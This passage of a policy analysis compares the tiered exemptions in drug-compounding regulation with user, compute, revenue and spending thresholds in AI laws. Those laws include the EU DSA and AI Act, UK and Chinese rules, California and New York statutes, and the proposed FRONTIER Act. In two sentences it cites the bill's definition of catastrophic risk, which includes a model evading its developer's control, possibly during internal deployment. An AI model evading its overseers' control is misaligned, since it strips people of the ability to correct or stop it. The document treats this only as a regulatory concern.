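Many patients stayed on compounded versions. In early 2026 Novo Nordisk's chief executive estimated that about 1.5 million people in the United States were using them. Both figures come from organisations with a stake in the dispute, and they count different things, so they cannot be used to calculate a growth rate. But the business clearly continued after the shortages that had justified it ended.

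R Street's *Compounding Pharmacies and Compounded Medications* (2026) describes how compounders continued production by adding an ingredient, such as vitamin B12, or changing the dose size. Under section 503A, a product is not a copy if the prescriber decides that the change makes a significant difference for the individual patient.

Outsourcing facilities were less able to do this, because they mostly could not use the bulk ingredients without a shortage. So the end of the shortages gave the business a reason to move towards pharmacies that are exempt from federal manufacturing standards.

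The FDA's response in 2026 went through several stages:

- In February, Hims & Hers, a telehealth company, tried to sell a compounded version of the Wegovy pill and backed down under legal threats. The FDA sent 30 warning letters that month, as reported in Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*. Novo Nordisk also settled a patent lawsuit against a telehealth company.
- In April the agency warned ProRx, a compounder that had recalled tirzepatide and semaglutide because it could not be sure they were sterile. It also proposed to keep semaglutide, tirzepatide and a third GLP-1 drug, liraglutide, off the list of ingredients that outsourcing facilities may use. FDA officials had found no clinical need for them to make these drugs from bulk ingredients.
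- In June it sent 25 more letters, to telehealth companies that had made false or misleading claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026).
- On September 18 it warned Empower Pharmacy, a large compounder in Houston.

The Empower letter comes closest to a ruling on scale. A Taiwanese news summary, 康 (2026), *美FDA警示Empower Pharmacy複方用藥 503A藥局合規性受嚴格檢視*, reports that some prescriptions lacked an individual judgement that the patient needed a changed version, and others repeated the same wording for large numbers of patients. The FDA held that adding vitamin B12 or niacinamide did not by itself make a significant difference, and it treated Empower's production and shipping volume as a sign that the claimed differences were a pretext. It also criticised telehealth menus that steered doctors towards preset choices. A warning letter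 is not a court judgment, and Empower could still respond.

An FDA (2025) inspection record lists another of Empower's Houston addresses as an outsourcing facility, which is the stricter tier. The law classifies each address separately, so one company can have both kinds of site.

### Mass production or wider access?

Pitts (2026) argues in *The Vitamin Alibi* that compounders added a vitamin to pass off "regulatory evasion" as personalised medicine. The repeated wording in Empower's prescriptions supports this, since a reason that applies to thousands of people is unlikely to reflect each patient's individual needs.

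Parduhn (2026), in *'Selling and marketing snake oil'*, reports that defenders of compounding say it improves access, lowers prices and helps patients who need an individual version. The brand-name drugs are under patent, so there is no cheaper generic, and many patients lack insurance that covers the drugs. During the shortages, compounders were doing what the law allowed, and some patients could not reliably get the branded drug at any price.

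The American Action Forum accepts shortages as a reason for compounding, but not high prices. It argues that compounding leaves the causes of high prices in place and may weaken the pressure to address them. That seems right as policy, though it doesn't help a patient who can afford only the compounded version.

Wider access also doesn't justify exempting very large suppliers from manufacturing standards. Suppose a pharmacy has 100,000 GLP-1 patients and better manufacturing would cost it $1 million a year, or $10 per patient (these figures are invented). Fixed costs justify exempting a pharmacist who makes one bottle, but they are a weak reason to exempt this pharmacy. The American Action Forum proposes a safety floor for high-volume compounders, with more reporting of harm and more frequent inspections, and a measurable definition of "inordinate amounts". This would bring back the kind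 of volume test that Congress had thought too hard to enforce.

The problem does not seem to depend on shortages, judging by the case of ketamine. It is an approved anaesthetic, sold as an injection, that some clinics use against severe depression. Compounders make versions to swallow, dissolve under the tongue or spray into the nose, and telehealth companies ship some of them for unsupervised use at home. In Rhode Island, compounding pharmacies filled more than 90% of ketamine prescriptions between 2017 and 2023, according to data cited by R Street.

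The federal government is widening the lighter tier. In October 2026 the health department announced in its *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026) that it would not act against 503A compounders for using certain peptides. Lupkin (2026) reports in *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides* that the policy covers six peptides, all unapproved, and that small pharmacies may not be able to meet the demand. The department may reconsider if a safety problem emerges, but most 503A compounders do not report harm to the FDA, so a problem could take a long time to come to light.

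### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison is most useful where an AI law exempts a product because of the kind of product it is. Telehealth made it easy to collect a prescription for every patient, so the prescription requirement, which was supposed to keep compounding small, stopped limiting volume. California's companion-chatbot law exempts certain video-game characters with no limit on the number of players, so the exemption would still apply to one in a game with 50 million players. A legislature can avoid this by capping the exemption or setting a date to review it.

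Someone also has to notice when an exempt company grows. The FDA had poor production data for outsourcing facilities and almost none for the thousands of pharmacies in the more lightly regulated tier, where unnoticed growth was the main danger. An AI regulator would have the same problem if small providers did not have to report anything to it.

Voluntary entry would probably work even less well for AI. A bulk compounder that doesn't register is breaking the law, because drugs need approval unless an exemption applies. The United States has no general requirement that companies get approval before releasing an AI system, so a company that stays out of a voluntary scheme can usually keep releasing its systems as before.

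Other parts of the comparison do not hold. At a 503A pharmacy, the named patient, the prescriber or the licensed pharmacist might notice a problem, and a state board can revoke the licence. A chatbot provider may know only a user's email address, and usually no professional reviews the conversation. Many AI products never had this protection, though Empower's preset menus suggest that it can weaken in compounding too.

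Testing costs also differ. A pharmacy has to test every sterile batch, but one set of tests can cover every company that rents the same AI model and leaves it largely unchanged. This weakens the case for excusing small AI providers from testing.

Drug batches, however, can fail one at a time, while identical copies of a model share every fault. Nobody can take back an injection, but a company can repair all the copies of its model on its own servers. It can't repair the copies that people have downloaded.

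Compounding also doesn't help us understand harms that can happen before an AI model has any customers, such as theft of the model, because a pharmacy poisons people only through the drugs it sells.

The biggest difference between compounders and chatbot providers may be how fast they can grow. A compounder has to buy equipment, hire staff and obtain licences in other states, which gives regulators some time to react. Even so, the FDA took ten months after inspecting Empower to send a warning letter. A chatbot provider can add copies of its chatbot as fast as it can rent computing power. If it started with 10,000 users and doubled that number every week, it would pass 10 million in ten weeks.

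## Laws triggered by the number of users

The Digital Services Act (DSA) adds its heaviest duties at 45 million monthly users in the European Union. ChatGPT was the first chatbot to pass a major user threshold. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, more than two and a half times the DSA threshold, but the extra duties will not bind ChatGPT until about the start of 2027. Other laws use very different numbers, and some take effect without any official decision.

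| Law | Number | Who counts | When the extra duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million a month | People in the EU who use the platform or search engine | Four months after the Commission notifies the company |
| UK Online Safety Act | 3, 7 or 34 million a month, depending on the service and its features | People in the UK who use the relevant part of the service | After Ofcom, the regulator, registers the service |
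| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 | Registered business users of a model in the EU | Only if the Commission decides to designate the model |
| China's rules on human-like AI | 1 million registered or 100,000 a month | Users of the service | On reaching either number, with no stated deadline |
| California SB 942 | More than 1 million a month | Visitors or users, with no stated place of residence | On passing the number |
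| California SB 243 | None | Not applicable | From the first user |

### Why ChatGPT's designation took so long

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates "intermediary services", which carry, store or help people find content from others. The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) describes duties that increase by tier. All intermediaries have some basic duties, services that host content have more, online platforms have more still, and "very large" platforms and search engines have the most. A service reaches the top tier when its EU users equal a tenth of the EU's population, on the reasoning that a failure at a service that large could harm people in many countries at once.

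Every year, a very large service must assess and reduce the risks it creates, including risks to minors, mental health and elections. It must also assess these risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The law firm Slaughter and May expects this process to be more dynamic for AI companies than for older services, because AI companies' models and features change so quickly. The company must also undergo independent audits and share data with approved researchers. Fines can reach 6% of global turnover, as Hajdari reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*.

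The counting method causes some delay. Every six months, platforms and search engines publish their average monthly users over the previous six months. Averaging stops one unusual month from pushing a service over the threshold, but it understates the size of a service that is growing fast. A service whose users doubled every month would have 137 million users in its latest month by the time its six-month average reached 45 million.

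ChatGPT search grew more slowly than that, but its average still rose from 11.2 million to 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, according to Search Engine Land. That left it 3.7 million short of the threshold. The next figure, for April to September, was 120.4 million. If the six-month average rose steadily in between, it passed 45 million in April 2025. The whole process then looks like this:

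| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Probable crossing to published figure | April to October 21, 2025 | 6 months |
| Published figure to designation | October 21, 2025 to August 31, 2026 | 10 months |
| Designation to compliance | August 31, 2026 to about January 1, 2027 | 4 months |

The total is about 20 months. (Hajdari gives the end of November as the deadline, but the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives January 2027, which fits a four-month period better.) Meanwhile the number of users kept rising, reaching 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

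Designation can be much faster. Shein, an online clothes shop, reported 108 million users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it two months later. If two months is enough when the type of service is clear, ChatGPT's designation took ten months most likely because the Commission had to work out whether the law covered chatbots at all. The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox on the same day as ChatGPT, so it might also have held some decisions back to announce them together. The American government's threat to retaliate against countries whose digital rules target its companies may have added to the delay.

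In November 2025, four weeks after OpenAI published its figure, the Commission concluded in its report that the 45 million threshold was "well calibrated". It cited Shein and the shopping site Temu as evidence that designation is fast. ChatGPT's case weakens the claim about speed but has little bearing on whether 45 million is the right number.

### Classifying ChatGPT and counting its users

The Commission had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was. Which of its users to count was a separate legal question, though the two are easy to confuse.

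The DSA's top tier covers only search engines and online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public. A chatbot writes its own answers, so it is not obviously either. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) discusses an argument by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues that a generative model does not host users' information, because the model produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for the model's answers, but point out that users supply the prompts and that paying users can publish "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT with added instructions and knowledge. They therefore see ChatGPT as a search engine with some features of a platform.

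When OpenAI reported about 159 million users in April 2026, the Commission was still assessing how to classify ChatGPT (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). In August it reached a similar view, describing ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine partly because it can search the web (PPC Land, 2026).

Even if OpenAI had reported 400 million users, the Commission would still have had to decide whether ChatGPT was a search engine. The next chatbot with web search should be easier to classify. But a companion chatbot that never searches the web and doesn't publish its users' content could have 60 million users and still be outside the top tier. Lorente and Gardhouse would also count chatbots without web access as search engines, since their answers draw on training data from the internet. That reading seems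 too broad, because the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search websites.

The number of users depends on who counts as having used the relevant service. OpenAI reports only the users of ChatGPT's search feature. Lorente and Gardhouse would include everyone who uses ChatGPT, because it runs searches automatically, for at least 46% of prompts by one estimate.

This made no difference in October 2025, when the narrower count was already far above the threshold, but it probably did six months earlier. ChatGPT had 41.3 million EU search users then, so it needed only 3.7 million more users who never triggered a search to reach 45 million under the broader count. It very likely had them, so counting everyone would have put it over the threshold at least one reporting period sooner.

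WhatsApp's users, like ChatGPT's, are counted by feature. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 based on the 51.7 million users of its public Channels feature, leaving out private messaging. This method makes sense for a law about public content, but less sense for chatbots, where the most worrying conversations may not involve search.

### Small but risky services in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 has the same difficulty. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* (July 2026), which lists services with extra duties, includes ChatGPT Search among search engines with more than 7 million monthly UK users. Ofcom adds that it has not found that these duties cover ChatGPT's answers when they are not search content. The extra duties might therefore not apply when a teenager confides in ChatGPT without triggering a search.

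Every service the Act covers must deal with illegal content and, where relevant, protect children. Services in certain categories have extra duties, including publishing transparency reports and, for the top category (Category 1), giving users more control over what they see. A service where users share content enters Category 1 above 34 million UK users if it recommends content to them, or above 7 million if it also lets them forward or share what they find. Services with private messaging enter Category 2B at 3 million UK users.

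Parliament had meant to allow for smaller services as well. The bill originally required a Category 1 service to meet conditions on both size and features. Baroness Morgan, a former culture secretary, proposed changing "and" to "or", so that a service could qualify without a large audience. Carnegie UK's *Bringing small high-harm platforms into the Online Safety Bill* supported the change, and the government accepted it in September 2023.

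In early 2024 Ofcom nevertheless advised ministers to set thresholds based on user numbers. Leaders of suicide-prevention, mental health and anti-hate charities wrote to the prime minister to object. They wanted Category 1 to include "small but risky" services, such as forums where people discuss suicide. The government followed Ofcom's advice. In February 2025 a minister told the Commons that the thresholds were unlikely to cover such services, but that the duties on illegal content would still apply to them (Hansard, 2025).

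In a letter to Baroness Kidron (UK Parliament, 2025), the government gave two reasons for using the number of users. A threshold based only on features risked covering hundreds of small, low-risk services, because a hobby forum may have the same features as a dangerous one. The Act also did not allow the minister to let Ofcom or coroners decide which services should qualify.

Morgan was unconvinced and told the Lords that Ofcom had "ridden roughshod" over the risk from small but harmful platforms, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025). The Lords voted 86 to 55 to regret that the regulations left those platforms out, according to UK Parliament's record. A vote of regret does not block regulations, so the thresholds took effect. Ofcom confirms in its *FAQs* (2026) that it cannot register a service with too few users, however risky the service is.

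Both sides had a point. The government was right that features alone are a poor guide to danger, but that is a reason to let somebody judge each service's risk, which the Act did not permit, rather than to ignore small services. It is unclear how much the extra duties would have achieved, because tools that hide distressing posts may do little on a forum whose members came to read them. The duties on illegal content, which apply to services of any size, may matter more there, provided Ofcom enforces them.

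The UK process has also been slow. Ofcom finished the first register about 33 months after the Act became law, and it is still consulting on several of the extra duties. A company that appeals does not have to carry out those duties until the appeal ends. The rules do help with fast growth in one way, because Ofcom can average the users of a service less than six months old over the period since launch.

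### User numbers as evidence in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives officials more discretion than the UK law does. Its heaviest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

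Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision. Five concern the model itself: its number of parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and capabilities. The other two concern its reach. One is its impact on the EU market, which is presumed to be high once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The other is the number of registered end users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

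Passing 10,000 business users makes designation more likely but triggers no duties by itself, because the Commission still has to decide. A designated developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can ask the Commission to reconsider starting six months after designation.

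This approach lets the Commission act against a capable model that has few users, a power Ofcom lacks over small forums. But developers cannot be sure in advance what duties they will owe, and a small developer may find that harder to plan for than a fixed threshold.

A count of business users also captures some people whom a consumer count misses, because each business may pass the model on to its own customers. But it is crude, since a self-employed maths tutor and a bank with 20 million customers each count as one. The threshold of 10,000 is also not especially high. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which gives organisations access to OpenAI's models, passed that number of customers worldwide during 2023, although many were presumably outside the EU.

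### China's assessments at launch and after growth

China combines a uniform duty with a scaled one. Its interim measures on human-like AI services, in force since July 15, 2026, cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that do not involve such interaction.

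The final text, as translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires a provider to carry out a safety assessment and send a report to the provincial internet regulator in any of these circumstances:

- it launches a human-like service, or adds human-like functions to an existing one;
- new technology significantly changes the service;
- the service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
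- there is a safety risk that may affect national security or the public interest;
- the authorities specify some other circumstance.

A Chinese-language summary by the law firm Han Kun (2026) gives the same list. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the first assessment as due before launch. The rules refer only to launching the service, but app stores have to check that a provider has done its assessment before they list the app, so anything that people get from an app store has to be assessed first. The timing is less clear for a chatbot that runs only on a website.

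The launch assessment applies even to a service with no users, so a company cannot avoid it by staying small. The later assessment comes after 100,000 people have used the service for a month, when the regulator can ask for evidence that does not exist at launch. The report must cover how many people use the service, how long they use it, how old they are, complaints, and how the company has dealt with users in crisis. Before launch, a company can only describe its plans for most of this.

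China's threshold is also very low, at about one in 14,000 of the country's people, compared with one in ten of the EU population for the DSA. It should cover most commercially successful companion apps, but it does not distinguish an app with 100,000 users from one with 50 million. To do that, the measures rely on a general requirement that moderation staff and technology suit the size of the service.

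Several other duties apply to all providers, regardless of how many users they have. Providers must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and step in when a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

The measures set no deadline for the assessment after a service reaches the threshold and no method for averaging monthly users. Provincial regulators review the reports every year, but it is not clear whether a service above the threshold must produce a new report each time. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $30,000). A company with a million users could easily pay that, so an order to stop the service would be a much stronger threat.

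A new company with no customers still has to pay the fixed cost of a full assessment, because the measures include no shorter version for small providers. Whether this requirement is worthwhile depends on how much an assessment costs and how many dangerous designs it catches before anyone uses them.

### California's two approaches

The California AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. It covers images, video and audio that AI has created or altered. Providers must offer a free tool for checking whether their system made a piece of content, let users add a visible label, and put a hidden label in the content. Legislators passed the law in 2024 and later moved its start date from January 2026 to August 2, 2026.

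SB 243, the companion-chatbot law, protects the people who talk to a chatbot, and its duties apply regardless of how many users the chatbot has. An operator must tell users that they are dealing with AI if they could reasonably think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

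The difference between California's two laws roughly fits the break-even test, though nothing suggests that legislators did this calculation. A detection tool is largely a fixed cost, and much of the harm from unlabelled content depends on how much of it circulates, so the test favours a threshold. A notice that the user is talking to a machine costs almost nothing to add, while a bad answer to a suicidal person can be fatal, so the break-even number of users is very low.

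SB 942's threshold still leaves a gap, because someone who wants to make a fake video of a politician can choose a generator with 900,000 users, which the law does not require to label anything.

Neither law requires an official to designate anyone, so neither creates a delay like ChatGPT's ten-month wait. The disadvantage is that each company decides for itself whether it meets the threshold. SB 942 does not specify whether the million visitors must be Californians or how many months a provider must stay above the threshold. A provider whose generator had 1.2 million visitors in March and 900,000 in April cannot tell from the definition whether its duties have lapsed.

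### What a user count misses

Most of these laws count the users of a product, although people often use a model through another company's product. Suppose 200 apps run on the same model and each has 1 million monthly users in the EU. Up to 200 million people rely on the model, but each app reaches only about 2% of the DSA threshold. Adding up the apps' figures would count some people several times, and the model's developer may see only the requests each app sends. SB 942 partly addresses this by making large providers require licensees of any size to keep the hidden labels working.

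A chatbot can also come under stricter rules because it is part of a larger product. The social network X has 115.1 million monthly users, according to the European Commission's list of designated services. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into X, under X's existing designation. It did not have to show that Grok itself had 45 million users, the threshold an identical chatbot on its own website would have had to reach first.

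User thresholds are harder to apply to models with openly released weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them without an account. The developer can count downloads, but these are a poor measure of use. One download might serve a company of 50,000 people, while an automated system might download the same file a thousand times for testing. People also compress, modify and republish the weights under other names. If 10,000 people run a model on their own computers, there are in effect 10,000 services with one user each, and none of them reaches a threshold.

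Annex XIII has a similar problem because it counts registered users, and people who download weights may never register with anyone. The Commission would then have to rely on the annex's other criteria, such as capability. A count can still capture some of an open model's use. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people will reach them through a hosting company that knows its customers. But someone who wants to remove the safeguards and avoid attention is more likely to run a private copy, so the uncounted use may include much of the worst misuse.

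Because nobody can recall downloaded weights, a duty to test an open model has to apply before release, when it has no users. In California, from January 2027, a website that offers generative AI models for download may not knowingly provide one that fails to add the hidden labels to its output. This rule has no user threshold, but it covers only labelling, and people can still obtain copies of such models elsewhere.

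User counts also leave out people who don't use an AI system but are affected by it. If one person directs 5,000 agents that each send 200 messages a day, the agents could reach up to a million people daily, but the service would record one active user. If 30 bank employees use a model to screen 2 million loan applications, the count is 30 and excludes the applicants. For these systems, the number of actions or people affected would be a better measure of possible harm, but providers may find both harder to count than accounts.

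Someone who opens an app once in a month adds as much to its monthly user count as someone who talks to it every evening. A companion app with 100,000 users who each spend two hours a day on it would account for 6 million hours of conversation in a 30-day month. A search assistant with 45 million users who each spend five minutes a month on it would account for 3.75 million. The DSA would put only the search assistant in its top tier. China's rules would require a new assessment of the companion app, including how long people spend on it, but only because it had 100,000 users. With 99,000, it would fall below the threshold despite having almost as many hours of conversation.

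## Laws triggered by training compute, revenue and spending

Most laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, apply based on training compute rather than the number of users. Some also depend on how much money the developer earns or spends. A company can therefore have duties under these laws before it has any customers, while a company whose chatbot has 50 million users may have none because another company trained the model.

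### Why these laws don't count users

Frontier laws aim at catastrophes, which may need only one user or none. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, is typical. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

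- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A single competent attacker is enough for the first of these, and a model could evade control during internal deployment.

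The other reason is timing. A duty to test a model before release needs a trigger that exists before release, and a developer can work out training compute in advance. For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total was about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta chose both numbers before training began, so it could have given a regulator this estimate months ahead.

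Training compute is only a proxy for danger. It works as long as models trained with more compute are usually more capable and capability is what makes a catastrophe possible.

### The laws already enacted

The EU has the lower of the two main compute thresholds. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that Llama 3.1 405B exceeds. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. There is no revenue test, so a small company that trains a large enough model has the same testing, security and incident-reporting duties as Google. Developers of general-purpose models below 10^25 must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

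California's SB 53 sets its training compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and reserves most duties beyond basic reporting for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties include submitting confidential summaries of risks from internal use. Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to these large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

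Raising the revenue threshold from its original $100 million to $500 million extended the relief meant for startups to companies with revenue between the two figures. Those companies probably did not need it. It is reasonable to assume that an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. At those rates, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A company that can spend that much on one model can probably afford to write a safety framework. The revenue threshold will make more sense if computing becomes so cheap that a 30-person company can train such a model.

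New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, resembles California's law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both state laws apply a revenue test only to large frontier developers, so their basic duties depend on compute alone. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. Illinois has since passed SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related frontier-safety statutes.

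The laws set different thresholds but have common ground. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The disagreement is mainly about which developers the requirement should cover.

### The gap in the June 2026 draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which had two tiers. The lower tier covered developers that trained a model past the compute threshold and earned more than $50 million in the previous year. The upper tier began at $500 million in revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

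According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, developers in the lower tier would have had to publish a transparency report with each release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those in the upper tier would also have needed a published safety framework and an audit every six months. The commentary suggests that the lower tier would have been nearly empty at first, because almost every developer was then either in the upper tier or outside the scheme.

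Even the lower tier required revenue, which left a gap. AI laboratories can raise billions of dollars from investors years before they sell anything. A laboratory with $5 billion in the bank, a model trained with well over 10^26 operations and no product would have had no duties, not even to report the model's theft. This exemption is very badly placed, because theft and loss of control can happen before a laboratory has customers.

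### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, known as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee the same day. The bill has three tiers, and each includes all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | How a developer enters it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
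| Frontier developer | It has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | It also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual independent audit; register with the government; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
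| Very large frontier developer | It also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Pay a government-licensed verification organisation to assess its safety continuously |

An auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, so a developer could pass the audit every year by faithfully following a weak one. A verification organisation instead judges whether the framework and everything around it are good enough, which the bill defines as making the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

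The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and are reapplied on the first day of each month, so a developer reaches $1 billion in spending by averaging about $333 million a year. That is a third of the rate in Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative statute, which would start at $1 billion in a single year. A developer that becomes large gets at least 90 days to publish its framework. This is quicker than the 20 months that ChatGPT's designation took under the EU's Digital Services Act, mostly because the developer works out for itself whether it meets the thresholds and no official has to designate it.

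All three tiers would be subject to emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

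This power covers every frontier developer, but only very large developers have to retain a verification organisation, which must refer any imminent catastrophic risk it finds to the Secretary within 72 hours. To learn of such risks at a basic frontier developer, the government would depend mainly on the incidents that the developer itself reported.

### Did the bill close the gap?

The revision closed part of the gap. The lowest tier now depends on compute alone, so a laboratory without revenue is covered from the day it begins training a large enough model. But the two higher tiers require both revenue and spending. The table applies the schemes to four hypothetical developers. Each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its yearly revenue and spending have not changed for three years.

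| Developer | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI development spending | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory funded by investors, no product | $0 | $2 billion | Basic | No duties | Basic |
| Young company with a first product | $30 million | $500 million | Basic | No duties | Large |
| Established software company | $600 million | $300 million | Large | Large | Basic |
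| AI giant | $20 billion | $15 billion | Large | Large | Very large |

The bill's clearest improvement is its spending test, which covers young companies that spend heavily but earn little. Every revenue-based scheme treats these companies lightly.

The laboratory in the first row spends $6 billion in 36 months, six times the amount needed for the large tier, but it stays in the basic tier because it earns nothing. A developer owes a transparency report only when it makes a model available to third parties, so the laboratory doesn't owe one if it keeps its model to itself. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and obey emergency orders, but it would need no framework, auditor or registration.

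The revenue condition seems to add little here. Revenue matters if the concern is whether a firm can afford to comply, but a firm that can spend $1 billion on AI development can afford an audit. A hypothetical $5 million audit would be 0.5% of that spending. Dropping the revenue condition from the large tier would close the rest of the gap.

The software company is large under SB 53, but its $900 million in spending falls just short of the FRONTIER Act's large tier. The July version of the Act barred states from imposing new substantive duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois. If the clause had displaced SB 53's duty to publish a framework, neither law would have required the company to publish one.

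The definition of spending covers the costs of developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, regardless of how a company classifies them in its accounts. This stops a company from reducing its total by treating an expense as a long-term investment. But because security and evaluation count, a developer with $980 million in other costs would become large by spending $20 million on safety tests. The effect is probably small, since few companies will skip tests to avoid an audit, but a legislature could prevent it by excluding security and evaluation. The definition does not mention the cost of running a finished model for customers.

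### The proposals of late 2026

By early December, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. The tiers described above are from the act's July version. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, and like the other two, it would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, who led the July bill, has not formally joined the revised one.

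If stronger state laws survive, a developer has to check its position under each scheme separately. The software company above would keep its duties in California whatever tier Congress put it in. That is good for safety, but it adds some work for the company's lawyers, who would have to track one revenue figure for a calendar year and another for a rolling three-year period.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. His announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, says the bill targets the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development. It would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. A licence cannot depend on user numbers, because a model has no users until the government approves it. The choice of threshold also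 matters more than in the FRONTIER Act, because a developer just above a licensing threshold may have to wait months to sell its product, whereas one just above a reporting threshold only has to write some documents.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Jacobs' office, proposes rules for "frontier" models and labs but gives no threshold in computing operations or dollars. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, including internal deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block models that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

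The SAFE AI draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require a developer to set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing them. The other schemes impose duties on a developer that trains past 10^26 operations, but don't limit how large a model it can train. Most of the draft's measures would start only 18 months after enactment, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. The delay also affects the threshold, since a compute figure chosen in 2026 could be badly out of date by 2028.

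### How a compute figure loses its meaning

As time passes, a legal threshold set at a fixed number of training operations covers more models that are no longer at the frontier and misses more models that are dangerous.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations of training compute, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26, with 90% confidence in each range. It also projects that each year will add more models than the one before.

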